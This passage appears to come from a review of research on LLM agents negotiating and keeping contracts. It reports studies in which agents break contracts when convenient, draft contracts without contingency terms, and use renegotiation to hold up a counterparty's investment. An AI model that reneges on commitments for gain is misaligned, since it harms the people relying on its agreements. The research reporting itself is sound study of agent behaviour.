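Cooperation is harder when nothing enforces contracts automatically. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* found that language-model agents tend to break contracts when it suits them and also write poor ones. The agents got less value from their contracts than a simple rule that makes gradual concessions did. They also left out terms for changing circumstances, although being able to express such terms is a main advantage of ordinary language over code.

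The most direct test of revocability is the hold-up experiment described earlier, in which an option contract that excluded renegotiation could protect the investment. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* also tested a version that the agents could renegotiate. That version had raised investment in an experiment with people, but it didn't protect the investment between the two agents. People may feel bound by an agreement they could reopen, while an agent instructed to maximise profit may just use the chance to bargain again. The experiment used a single simplified game, so other agents may behave differently. If the result holds more widely, agents will lose more from keeping commitments revocable than experience with people suggests.
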